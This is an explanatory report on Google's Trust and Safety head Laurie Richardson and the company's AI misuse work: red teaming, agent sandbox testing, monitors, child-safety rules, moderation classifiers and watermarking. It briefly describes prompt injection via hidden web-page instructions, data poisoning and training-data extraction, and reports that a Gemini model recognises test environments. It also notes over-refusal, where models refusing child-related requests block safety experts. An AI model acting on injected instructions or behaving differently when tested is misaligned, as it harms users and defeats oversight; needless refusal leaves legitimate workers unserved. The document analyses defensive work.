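# Laurie Richardson on the misuse of generative AI: the public record of Google's head of Trust and Safety

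## Who Laurie Richardson is and what she answers for at Google

Laurie Richardson is Google's Vice President for Trust and Safety, the part of the company that writes and enforces the rules against abuse of its products. In that role she has spoken and written about the misuse of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Misuse here means people using such a tool to do harm, for instance to defraud or impersonate someone. Her organisation also has work to do on the separate problem of models that produce harmful content unprompted.

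Richardson came to Google from government, where she was chief of staff of the US Treasury under President Obama. At Google she was Vice President for Strategic Response and a senior adviser to the chief executive before she took over Trust and Safety. This history comes from a short profile by the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), a non-profit that supports the running of elections. Google's own biography covers only her current job, leading the global team that develops policies and technology to protect users and platforms from abuse.

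Neither biography gives the date she took the post. Kristie Canegallo was running Trust and Safety in February 2019, and Richardson signed as its head in May 2024, so she took over between those dates. Google still listed her in the role in June 2026, which is the latest dated confirmation. The case that she still holds it in December 2026 rests on the absence of any news of a successor.

### What a Trust and Safety organisation does

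In *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, the writer Dean Jackson (2025) uses "trust and safety" for the profession that writes the rules of social media platforms, supervises how they work and enforces them. He adds that many people in research and advocacy think the field is at a turning point, mostly for the worse. Google's trust and safety work has always covered more than social media, because the company also runs a search engine, an email service, maps, photo storage and an advertising business, each of which attracts its own kind of abuse.

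The fullest plain account of the job before generative AI is Canegallo's *Meet the teams keeping our corner of the internet safer* (2019). She described thousands of people, including lawyers, engineers, data scientists and former police officers, who dealt with everything from petty email scams to child sexual abuse material. In outline, policy staff wrote rules precise enough to apply consistently, and software searched hosted content for likely violations. By 2019, the software was the first to find most of the terrorist material that Google removed. Specialists in the relevant language or subject then reviewed what the software had found and took it down. Hate speech was harder to handle this way because slang and legal standards differ between countries, and Canegallo expected automatic detection of it to take time.

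Canegallo reported that in 2017 the team pulled 3.2 billion ads that broke Google's policies and blocked 79 million that tried to lure people to sites loaded with malicious software. She also reported that YouTube removed more than 7 million videos and blocked 224 million comments between July and September 2018. She named accuracy and scale as the two goals, but these figures measure only scale. She did not report how many violations the team missed or how many acceptable posts it removed by mistake.

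On YouTube, users upload videos and Google decides whether they may stay, but with generative AI, Google's own product makes the content. Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the chatbot built on them, gives a user the requested picture or message before any reviewer could see it. Taking it down afterwards is therefore not much of a remedy, and enforcement has to happen earlier, when the model is trained and when the user makes a request. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), a company paper that Richardson introduced, describes both steps. Google added a set of prohibited uses for generative AI to its older content policies, trains its models towards acceptable answers, and places safeguards where a person enters a prompt and where the model returns its output.

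The older task also remains, and it now includes AI-made material that people upload to Google's services. The company has had to write new rules for this material. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic content that they have meaningfully altered or generated. In September 2023, Google updated its political advertising rules to require election advertisers to disclose synthetic images, video or audio that realistically portray events.

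### What she has said, and what Google has said under her name

Richardson's public record on generative AI is small, and most of the text in it is not hers. Her own words appear in a 2024 keynote in Paris, two scams advisories (Google's periodic public notices of current fraud methods) from November 2024 and November 2025, and her introductions to three company reports from May 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. The rest of each report is corporate text that draws on the work of many teams, including some outside her organisation.

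The difference matters when someone attributes a method or a promise to her. Her signed foreword from May 2024 had four short paragraphs. She wrote that Google's approach to AI "must be both bold and responsible", named the four phases of the company's development process and promised that the approach would change as the technology did. She did not mention fraud, impersonation or any other particular misuse, and she gave no figures. All the specific claims in that paper are Google's, and she endorsed them by introducing it.

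Talks are scarcer still, and the Paris keynote appears to be her only speech on generative AI with a public text. IFES carries her profile but mentions no event and does not explain why the profile is there. My guess is that it is because IFES says her job includes keeping Google "a trusted source of information", which would interest an election body. The profile could still be a lead to another speech, since in 2024 more than a billion people had the chance to vote and Google was publishing its plans for labelling synthetic election content.

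### The AI Responsibility Lifecycle

In May 2024 Richardson introduced the AI Responsibility Lifecycle, Google's process for developing AI in four phases: research, design, govern and share. A separate set of security practices, the Secure AI Framework, applies to all four. In her foreword to the paper, she wrote that research and design "foster innovation", while govern and share deal with risk assessment, testing, monitoring and transparency. In the body of the paper, though, much of the protective work happens in the first two phases.

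**Research.** Google's researchers had published more than 300 papers on responsible AI since 2012. This research is a phase of development because some of its findings inform later decisions. A 2023 taxonomy of the harms that algorithmic systems do in society informs Google's pre-launch risk assessments. Another 2023 paper, from the company's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed ways to get early warning of dangerous abilities in more powerful models, such as skill at cyberattacks. Google uses that paper in decisions about training, deployment and security. Two studies from 2024 deal more directly with misuse. One looked at how to limit generative AI that exploits people's cognitive biases or misrepresents information, and the other offered a way to automatically find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Google also includes opinion research in this phase. With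 the polling firm Ipsos, it surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, and most expected AI to be a force for good in areas such as healthcare and education over the next 25 years.

**Design.** Google first writes policies for a product, then trains the model to follow them. It does this through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers. Because a trained model can still fail, Google adds the safeguards around prompts and outputs, and it revises the policies as users report problems. This phase also covers security. The paper's example is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions in the text a model receives, much as older attacks inserted code into databases. Google also treats provenance, or information on how content was made and edited,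 as part of design. Its main provenance tool is SynthID, an invisible watermark for content from its own AI tools. In 2024 Google conceded that such techniques were "still nascent and case-specific".

The **Govern** phase covers the decision to release a model or product and what happens afterwards. Google assesses the risks of the model and of the product built on it separately, since the same model may be harmless in one setting and risky in another. For a model, reviewers document the likely benefits and harms of different uses, drawing on academic literature, outside experts and in-house research. Testers also attack the systems to find failures before outsiders do, a practice known as red teaming. After release, Google monitors inputs, outputs, live traffic and its own staff's access patterns. It collects users' ratings, pays outsiders for reporting bugs, studies social media, and uses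 language models to spot abusive content. When an urgent attack appears, Google aims to block both that attack and likely imitations.

In this phase, Google treats it as an open question whether a protection belongs in the model or in the application. The company points out that whoever deploys a model may have more control over the setting in which people use it, so the application will probably need protections too. That is reasonable as engineering, but it also determines who is responsible for protection. Google keeps that responsibility for the Gemini app, because it both makes and deploys the model. When a business builds its own service on Google Cloud, part of the responsibility passes to the customer. Google Cloud has its own launch reviews, and in April 2024 it engaged the cybersecurity firm Coalfire to assess its risk management against one standard from the US standards agency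 NIST and one from the international body ISO.

**Share.** Google publishes technical reports and model cards, which are short summaries of a model's function, limits and test results. It gave the UK's AI Safety Institute access to some of its most capable models, and it launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In February 2024 it released Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download, along with a toolkit that helps outside developers set safety policies and build classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories such as abusive or acceptable. Misuse of downloadable models is harder to detect, because much of the monitoring in the govern phase depends on watching a model's traffic, which Google cannot do when the model runs on someone else's computer.

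The lifecycle describes the work to be done fairly completely, but as a system of control it has a gap at the most important point, the decision to launch. Google wrote in 2024 that red teaming helps "to inform launch decisions", without specifying any result that would stop a launch or naming a person or committee with the power to stop one. The wording of the third report (Google, 2026) is firmer. It describes expert reviews that confirm whether a launch meets Google's responsibility standards, and a phased expansion that leaves time for safety work in different languages and regions.

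### Who is responsible for what

The division of labour behind the lifecycle dates from the spring of 2024. That April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in a note titled *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where the company was investing more in testing and in evaluations, which are structured tests of a model or product against known risks and written policies. Pichai said the changes would create clearer accountability at every level. He did not name the teams or give their size, and neither did the company paper of the following month, which repeated his account almost word for word.

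From April 2024, Richardson's organisation continued to write and enforce product policies and took a larger part in testing Google's own AI. The laboratory that builds the models handled research on responsible AI, and product divisions such as Google Cloud kept some of the reviewing. The lifecycle she introduced runs across the company, and other people were in charge of large parts of it.

In August 2026, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on an internal email the newspaper had reviewed, that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the arm of Google that runs lobbying and public policy. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of Woo's report, the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological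 effects of chatbots on users. The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

Staff objected to the move, telling managers that it would weaken their independence and limit what they could see of the Gemini teams' work. Google turned down some who asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind. DIGITIMES also reports a concern that the team would become less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech, lists much the same fears about access, independence and detecting threats. Shopifreaks only summarises the *Journal*'s report, so it adds no independent evidence of these fears. It also includes Google's reply that moving its responsibility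 teams closer together will give them more influence over the safety of what it builds.

The objection had more force because Demis Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive earlier that month. He wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would keep advising the laboratory's leaders. Three DeepMind engineers anonymously told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence as its parent company absorbed it. Their complaint resembles that of the 90, though it was about DeepMind as a whole rather than the responsibility team.

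The 2026 decision is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier reasoning in Pichai's note. In 2024 the company moved responsibility researchers into DeepMind so that they would be close to the models, and in 2026 staff objected to leaving because they would lose sight of them. Google now puts more weight on having its responsibility teams near one another. That has some merit, since a risk that one team finds in a model may call for a rule or filter that another team has to write, but it doesn't address the concern about independence. A safety team depends on managers who want to ship models if it sits inside a laboratory, and on managers whose job is to defend the company in public if it sits inside a lobbying and policy arm. Which is worse for candid findings probably depends on whether the testers can still see new models early, and Google's reply leaves that unclear.

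It is unclear how the move affects Richardson. Before the move, the team was in DeepMind, not Trust and Safety, so its testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was outside her organisation. Google has not explained publicly how the team will now work with hers, and it would be a guess to say that either reports to the other.

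## Testing generative AI products, and the added rules for children

The Content Adversarial Red Team, or CART, is the part of Google's AI testing that most clearly belongs to Richardson's organisation. Its members try to get Google's generative AI products to produce harmful content before the public does. The team was new when Richardson introduced her first report in May 2024. Google did not name it in the report, and wrote only that it had built a team to look for "new and unexpected patterns" in these products.

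A Google job advertisement online that month described the testing method as "unstructured persona-based adversarial testing", meaning that a tester plays a particular kind of user and tries whatever that person might try, without a fixed list of prompts. The aim was to find "unknown unknowns", or harms that nobody had thought to test for. An analyst on the team would follow new forms of abuse on the open web, try them on Gemini and Google's AI search, write scripts that produce prompts in bulk, and sort the harmful results into types. Google warned applicants that they would see graphic and upsetting material.

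### How the red teams differ

CART looks for harmful content, such as a chatbot's convincing threat against someone's neighbour. A separate AI Red Team looks for security weaknesses, such as a chatbot that a web page can trick into sending its user's emails to a stranger. According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), the security team first decides who the imaginary attacker is, what that attacker can do and what they want, and then works out the steps they would take. Team members may try to extract a model's training data, corrupt the data it learns from, or hide malicious instructions in text that it will read. The two kinds of work overlap, and the security team draws on what Trust and Safety's content testers find.

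The security team also has strict rules. It may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. It may not touch real customer data, or bribe or threaten anyone. It logs everything it does so that the company's defenders can later compare what they caught with what they missed.

Outsiders do some of the testing too. Google takes part in live hacking events such as DEF CON, and in 2025 it added a separate programme for AI flaws to its existing rewards for bug reports. It also gives specialists early access. In its *Progress Report* (2026), the third that Richardson introduced, Google named Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and the UK's AI Security Institute as independent evaluators. It had been less open before. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, noted that Google mentioned "external raters" who red-team the Gemini app but did not name them.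 Google wrote in 2026 that the outside scrutiny confirms its models follow its safety practices, but it did not include the evaluators' findings.

Automated red teaming uses AI to carry out the attacks. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes training AI agents to find weaknesses in other AI systems, an approach that builds on the company's game-playing program AlphaGo. For the agent in its Chrome browser, Google uses a simpler method in which security researchers write varied attacks and language models expand on them. This allows far more attempts than people could make by hand, but because the attempts start from attacks that people thought of, they are less likely to turn up something entirely new.

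### What evaluations add

Google distinguishes red teaming, which deals with both known and unknown risks, from evaluation, which deals mainly with known ones. In a typical evaluation, testers score a model's answers to a set of prompts. Software can do some of the scoring and can write new prompts from a few examples by experts. Before launching Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google evaluated it for child safety harms and for its ability to persuade people, carry out cyberattacks and spread copies of itself.

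Evaluations are repeatable, unlike most red teaming. Google can run the same test on two versions of a product, rerun it after release to check that an update has not broken a safeguard, or use it to check whether a problem in one product has appeared in another. But an evaluation only finds the kinds of failure it was designed to detect. The two methods work best together because once a red team has found and described a new failure, someone can write a test for it. That is presumably why the CART advertisement asked for people who could sort failures into types as well as provoke them.

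### One product from assessment to release

In its 2025 report, Google uses NotebookLM, an AI research and writing assistant, as its example of a careful launch. The company's general process starts with a risk assessment to identify applications whose risks are large or new enough to need special testing and controls. The immediate team tested NotebookLM first, followed by a wider group in Google Labs. Then 50 trusted testers used it and kept diaries.

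By this stage Google has generally fine-tuned the model, given it standing instructions on how to respond, and set up filters against output such as suicide content or pornography. Google did not say which of these it used in NotebookLM.

Google released NotebookLM gradually. It opened a waiting list in the United States, later expanded to more than 200 countries and territories, and then added a pilot for organisations and a paid version. According to Google, the team used feedback to add safety measures before it let more people in. Monitoring continues after a launch like this, and teams can quickly block content flagged as illegal.

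The order of events is clear, but Google did not name any risk it found in NotebookLM or any measure it added. The diary study is also a weak test for misuse, because fifty volunteers can show where a product is confusing or unpleasant but are unlikely to behave like fraudsters. CART may well have attacked NotebookLM too, though Google does not mention this in its account of the launch.

The 2024 description of the AI Responsibility Lifecycle left open who can stop a launch, but the later reports are clearer. In 2025 Google wrote that executives with expertise in responsible AI examine the test results before they make a launch decision. In 2026 it wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Applications go through central risk reviews and several forums of their own. So for models, at least, Google DeepMind makes the formal decision, not Richardson's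 organisation.

### What the exercise counts leave out

By February 2025 CART had run "over 150" exercises. In 2025 it ran over 350, or about seven a week. Exercises from the first weeks of 2025 may be counted in both figures, so the total by the end of that year was roughly 500. If the team had been working for about a year when Google gave the first figure, its pace more than doubled in 2025.

Google does not define a testing exercise, so it is hard to know how much work each one involved. One could be an afternoon with a chatbot or several weeks with a video generator. The 2025 exercises were spread across text, audio, images, video and AI agents.

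Google has not published how many failures the exercises found, how serious they were, how many it fixed before release, or whether any of them delayed a launch. The CART figures measure only effort, whereas the removal figures that Kristie Canegallo gave in 2019 measured results, such as ads taken down. A low failure count would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the product was safe or that the testers didn't think of enough ways to make it fail. A more useful figure would be the number of serious failures that the public found after CART had finished testing a product.

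### Testing agents

The main addition in the 2026 report is testing for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or research on a user's behalf. A person can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but an agent may take dozens of steps across several websites, and a harmful step may come late and depend on something the agent read earlier.

Google's first response was to build a sandbox, an imitation of the online world in which testers can expose an agent to realistic attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket, and a page it visits contains hidden instructions to send the card details elsewhere. Testers can set up that page in the sandbox and watch what the agent does without risking a real card or website. Testing on the live internet would also raise legal problems and be hard to do at scale.

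In February 2026, Google was still introducing "Buddy Agents", automated monitors that log what the agent under test does and check in real time whether it is following the rules. It was also still developing a way to test agents over long interactions that use personal data. A new team, Novel AI Testing, leads the evaluation of advanced agents and of Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's own data.

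Google tests the Chrome agent and also builds safeguards into it. A second model reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that do not fit the user's intent. Another safeguard limits the agent to data related to the task, and a classifier checks each page for hidden instructions. The agent must also ask the user before it pays for something, posts on social media or uses a password. This lets the user stop some of the most damaging mistakes, provided they read the request before agreeing to it.

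*Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a version released in August, reports that the model can correctly recognise when it is in a test environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real customer, and better engineering may not remove this weakness in sandbox testing. Good behaviour in the sandbox is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave on the live web than it would be for ordinary software.

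### Two accounts of people and automation

Richardson has said little about testing. In her 2025 foreword, she mentioned "rigorous red teaming and evaluation processes" among the report's subjects. In February 2026 she said slightly more, giving two different accounts of how the work is divided between people and machines.

In the foreword to the 2026 report, Richardson wrote that Google had paired its long experience with "cutting-edge, automated adversarial testing", so that human experts could provide "critical oversight". The blog post announcing the report, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), has almost the same sentence, but its ending describes the testing as "driven by human expertise and supported by AI-enabled automation". Helen King, who co-wrote the post, was Vice President for Responsibility at Google DeepMind.

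The foreword describes machines searching for risks under human supervision, while the blog post describes people doing the searching with help from machines. The difference matters for the unknown risks that CART was set up to find, because a supervisor who reviews only what an automated system flags will miss any attack the system never tried. In the body of the report, Google describes CART's tests as "human-driven" and the automated ones as additional, which matches the blog post. The plans for agents are closer to the foreword. Both accounts may be accurate for different products, but Google gives no figures for how much of the testing people do.

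### Results for newer models

Google's model cards come closest to giving actual results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) compares how often the model and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke content policies in automated tests. Gemini 3 Pro did 10.4 percentage points better on text, but 3.1 points worse on answers about images and 0.2 points worse across multiple languages. In August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 points worse on text than the version before it and 0.48 points better across languages. In both cases, staff reviewed the apparent losses by hand and concluded that the great majority were false alarms or not egregious.

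These figures are only differences between two models. Google does not give either model's failure rate, so the numbers mean little. A rise of 1.17 percentage points would more than double a failure rate of 1%, but would hardly matter if the rate were 30%.

The human red teaming, done by specialists from outside the model's development team, gets even less space. For both models, Google DeepMind reported "no egregious concerns" beyond its strict policies. The Gemini 3 Pro card does list two main remaining risks: people can still use prompts to get past the model's safeguards, and its behaviour may get worse over a long conversation.

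Google discloses more about the most severe risks. It reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave expert testers modestly more help than the web did with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This reached a warning threshold, but not the level Google treats as critical.

Google has at least become quicker to publish its safety documents. In the spring of 2025, Kahn and Nolan reported in Fortune, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that the report had come out weeks after the model and that an AI governance expert found it "meager". Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October 2026, the same day as Google's post on the model's safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with independent testing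 for each of the first three.

Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa wrote that post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google has since released two more models in the family, which Kavukcuoglu announced in November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Richardson signed none of these posts.

### Children

Richardson herself has said very little about children and AI. She does not mention them in any of her three forewords or in the blog post with King. Google's commitments appear in the body of the reports and in statements by her colleagues.

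The oldest of them is a set of Safety by Design principles for generative AI from the organisation All Tech Is Human and Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. Companies that sign agree to build in protections against the use of AI for child sexual abuse and exploitation. Google listed the principles among the voluntary commitments it had signed by May 2024.

In 2025 Google wrote that products for users under 18 need additional testing and safeguards before launch, and that an application open to minors may have to meet requirements on parental supervision and age-appropriate content. The 2026 report repeats this in more general terms. Neither document lists the tests or the scores needed to pass them.

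According to their model cards, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash both met "required launch thresholds" for child safety set by Google's expert teams. This is a rare case in which Google has said publicly that a model must reach a certain result before release. It has not published the thresholds or how far above them the models scored, so outsiders cannot judge whether the thresholds are demanding.

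The fullest account of the rules for young users comes from Christy Abizaid, a Vice President in Trust and Safety responsible for global policy and standards. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* adapts her speech in Dublin on 11 March. Google gives no year, but Abizaid cited CART's total for 2025 and test results for Gemini 3, so she must have spoken in 2026. She also said that Google had committed to Thorn's principles "last year", which cannot be right if the company had signed them by May 2024.

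Abizaid described rules that apply only to minors, such as limits on content that promotes disordered eating or dangerous exercise. Some classifiers screen for known child sexual abuse material. Others check whether a request might break a policy, including the policies for teenagers, and block it or steer the model to a safer answer. Google also restricts how its models present themselves, because young people are especially likely to form emotional attachments to them. A model may not claim to be sentient, simulate a romantic relationship, flirt, or play a harmful character.

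The restrictions on romance and sentience are specific enough for an outsider to check by talking to the chatbot, but the rest is harder to assess. Despite its title, the roadmap has no dates or targets. All the teenage rules depend on a product identifying which users are children, and Abizaid did not explain how it does this. Her evidence was also mostly general. She cited the CART total and improvements in Gemini 3's resistance to flattery, hidden instructions and cyber misuse, but no results from the specialised youth safety evaluations that she said Google runs.

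Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team and worked at the company from 2004 to 2019, called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026. He told Reuters that companies were giving children new features without sufficient guardrails, in an interview published by Claims Journal as *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026). His concerns included suicide, psychosis and the loss of critical thinking when children rely on AI for answers. He had just become the first executive director of the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, where he wants to develop independent safety ratings similar to those from car crash tests.

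Siegel left Google before it had a generative AI chatbot, so he has no inside knowledge of how CART or the child-safety thresholds work. His institute's backers also include Google's competitor Anthropic and the foundation that controls OpenAI, another competitor, although he criticised those companies too. His main suggestion, which does not depend on inside knowledge, was that Google could easily let people switch off AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written parts of its search engine, just as they can already filter out sexually explicit results.

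A Google spokesman replied that parents can turn off a child's access to the search engine entirely, and that the AI features help children and teenagers learn. This does not answer the suggestion, because a parent who wants a child to have ordinary search results without AI-written answers would still have to block the whole search engine. Google did not explain why it could not offer a way to turn off only the AI answers.

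## The 2024 Paris speech: using AI to detect abuse and labelling AI-made content

In a speech in Paris in the autumn of 2024, Richardson described using AI to find abusive content that people put on Google's services, whereas red teaming tests for harm that Google's own models might produce. She also argued for labels that show users where a picture, video or recording comes from.

Richardson gave the speech as a keynote at Google's Responsible AI Summit. The public version is an edited excerpt, *Our ongoing work to build and deploy responsible AI* (2024), which Google published on Friday 4 October. According to an editor's note, the summit took place that week, so she spoke between 30 September and 4 October.

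### From an analyst's tip to a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but there are hardly any for a new kind of abuse. Richardson proposed generating more with a large language model. Starting from one insight by an abuse analyst, the model would write thousands of variations of an event, and Google would train a classifier on them. In a separate passage, she described the end of the process, in which a quickly built prototype automatically sends what it finds to the teams that enforce the rules.

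One of her examples was counterfeit goods. She gave no details, but the method might work like this. An analyst notices that some sellers of fake watches never name the brand. They say the watch comes from "the same factory" and hide the logo in the photo. The analyst describes the trick to a language model, which writes thousands of listings that use it for handbags, trainers and headphones, in several languages and with varied slang and spelling. The model should also write similar listings for genuine goods, such as a second-hand watch with a worn logo. Google trains a classifier on both sets, because without the genuine examples it may learn to flag every cheap watch. Google then runs the classifier over real listings. Staff check what it flags and remove the fakes, and Google can use their decisions to correct the classifier in the next round of training.

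This depends on how well the model predicts what sellers will write. If counterfeiters switch to a trick that the analyst didn't anticipate and the model didn't generate, thousands of examples of the old one won't help much.

Her other example, Russian disinformation narratives after the invasion of Ukraine, is probably harder. A journalist who debunks a false story has to repeat it, so a classifier trained to find the story may also flag the journalist's article.

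Richardson's claims were more cautious than the tone of the speech. Google aimed to build a model in days instead of weeks or months, but she did not say it had done so. She did report that in the last quarter alone, Google had doubled the number of languages covered by its on-device safety classifiers, which run on a user's own phone or computer. But she gave neither number, and a classifier can cover a language without being accurate in it. She said the prototypes had shown "impressive results", but Google was still testing the techniques against its accuracy standards.

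In December 2023, Richardson's colleague Susan Jasper, Vice President of Trust and Safety Solutions, wrote that Google was already experimenting with language models to build faster and more adaptable enforcement systems, according to Futurum Group's *Google Announces Strategies to Combat Misuse of AI In 2024 Elections*. Richardson was still describing prototypes more than nine months later.

### The missing error rates

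To judge a detector, an outsider needs to know its recall (the share of abusive items it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of innocent items it wrongly flags). These two rates, and how common the abuse is, determine the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are abusive.

Even a low false positive rate can overwhelm a large service with mistaken flags, because nearly everything people post is innocent. Suppose a service gets 10 million posts a day, of which 0.3% are abusive. A classifier with 90% recall catches 27,000 of the 30,000 abusive posts. If it also flags 1% of the innocent posts, that adds 99,700 mistakes, almost four in five of its flags. At 30 seconds a post, staff would need more than 1,000 hours to check one day's flags. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the mistakes fall to 9,970 and precision rises from 21% to 73%.

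The worse of these classifiers classifies 99% of all posts correctly, so Google could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.7% accurate.

A classifier typically gives each item a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to act. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how developers set this threshold on trial data to reach a chosen precision or recall. A classifier with a lower threshold misses less abuse but flags more innocent posts. Google would therefore have to give both error rates at the same threshold, preferably for each language and type of abuse, but Richardson gave neither rate.

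### Later evidence on AI moderation

The 0.3% in the illustration is close to a real figure. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 that trained native speakers had labelled. None of the detectors they tried achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1, a language model released after they had collected the tweets, could catch most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many others. Many of the detectors' mistakes involved tweets that were crude without attacking a protected group, or that quoted hate without endorsing it. Results were particularly poor for non-European languages, which is a good reason not to infer much from the number of languages covered.

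The detectors were far better at ranking tweets than at classifying them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so reviewers who start with the highest scores can find a lot of hate quickly. That supports Richardson's decision to send detected content to enforcement staff, but the number of staff limits how much they can review. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system using reported moderator numbers and found that it would prevent only 24.5% of exposure to hate, on average across six languages.

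Hate speech is hard to detect because even people disagree about what counts as hate speech, and counterfeits may be easier. The study also did not test Richardson's proposal, a classifier for one narrow kind of abuse trained on machine-written examples, so it is better evidence about how hard the task is than about her method.

Another approach skips the training and has a language model look up relevant rules before it classifies an item. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), this raised accuracy from 46.7% to 82.1%. On a measure that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, the score rose from 8.1% to only 50.2%. This suggests that the model was still weak on rare kinds of abuse, and new kinds are usually rare at first. A variant with fewer false alarms still wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless items, which would be more than half a million posts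 a day on the imaginary service above.

Staff can't rely on a model's stated confidence to show which decisions are uncertain, either. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, found that the models' stated confidence was on average higher than their accuracy. Passing low-confidence items to people helped some models far more than others.

### What 43 specialists expected

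Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, asked 43 trust and safety specialists how generative AI was affecting their work. Four of the five researchers were at Google. The team held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The participants came from companies, civil society and universities in 15 countries. They wrote their experiences and predictions on cards and discussed them, and the researchers identified common themes.

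All five groups thought AI helped both attackers and defenders. Attackers could produce more harmful material, faster and with less skill. A romance scammer who once wrote to a few victims could now supervise chatbots writing to many more. Participants hoped for much the same defensive uses as Richardson, including automatic detection across more languages, and one imagined using machine-written training data, as she had proposed. But they saw most of this potential as unrealised, and they expected attacks to advance faster than defences at first.

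The balance differed by subject. In child safety, platforms recognise known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, so this method misses newly generated ones. Scam specialists expected their arms race with scammers to continue, with both sides better equipped. People who worked on elections thought AI might change little, because they were already overwhelmed by false material that politics made hard to moderate.

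Some participants feared that moderators would lose their jobs if the software worked well. One hate-speech specialist said that if software handled the obvious cases, managers might decide that the ambiguous ones left to people weren't serious and dismiss the staff.

The researchers also pointed out that a model that refuses any request about children blocks child-safety experts as well as abusers. This affects Richardson's method, which needs a model that will write abusive material on request. Google can presumably use a less restricted version in-house, but outside groups may have to turn to downloadable models with weaker safeguards.

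The workshops are evidence of what informed people believed, but they did not measure how well any detector works. Each subject had only one group. Kelley and colleagues acknowledged that the design may have influenced the answers. The participants met in Google offices, knew the company was involved, and had to write an optimistic story about AI reducing harm, so some of the optimism came from the exercise.

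### Richardson's case for provenance

Provenance avoids some of the guesswork in detection, because the maker of a file attaches information about its origin. Richardson made her fullest argument for it on 17 September, about two weeks before Paris, in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* (Richardson, 2024). She wrote that people make better-informed decisions about a photo if they know whether it came from a camera, editing software or generative AI. She announced that Google's image search would show this information where a file contained it, and that the company's advertising systems would begin using it to enforce key policies. Google was also exploring how to tell YouTube viewers when footage came from a camera. She repeated the general argument in Paris, without these product plans.

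The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, develops the standard she was promoting. Google joined its steering committee in 2024. A camera or AI tool that follows the standard writes a record of how it made the file and adds a cryptographic signature, so that later tampering is detectable. Editing software can add its own steps to the record. A platform then checks the record against a list of trusted sources, for instance to confirm that a photo came from the camera model it names.

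The record can hold a lot of detail, but it is easy to lose because it is metadata attached to the picture, not part of the visible image. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many uploads remove it.

Google embeds its SynthID watermark in the image itself. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that a program called an encoder makes invisible changes to an image after a model has generated it, and a matching decoder later checks for them. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image generator.

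In the team's own tests of a version of SynthID for partner companies, the decoder found 99.72% of marked images after the harshest settings of 30 common edits, while the next-best system found 83.37%. The researchers had set the threshold to wrongly flag about 0.1% of unmarked images. After the harshest combinations of edits, SynthID found 98.06%. These figures are impressive for ordinary edits, but they don't measure resistance to deliberate attempts to remove or forge the mark. Gowal and colleagues wrote that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive.

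OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both systems because the C2PA record carries more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive if the record is lost.

Using both is still no guarantee. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and digital fingerprints under realistic attacks. The Decoder reported that only 20 gave high confidence. Those required either a valid C2PA record that matched the file or a watermark that led to such a record in storage.

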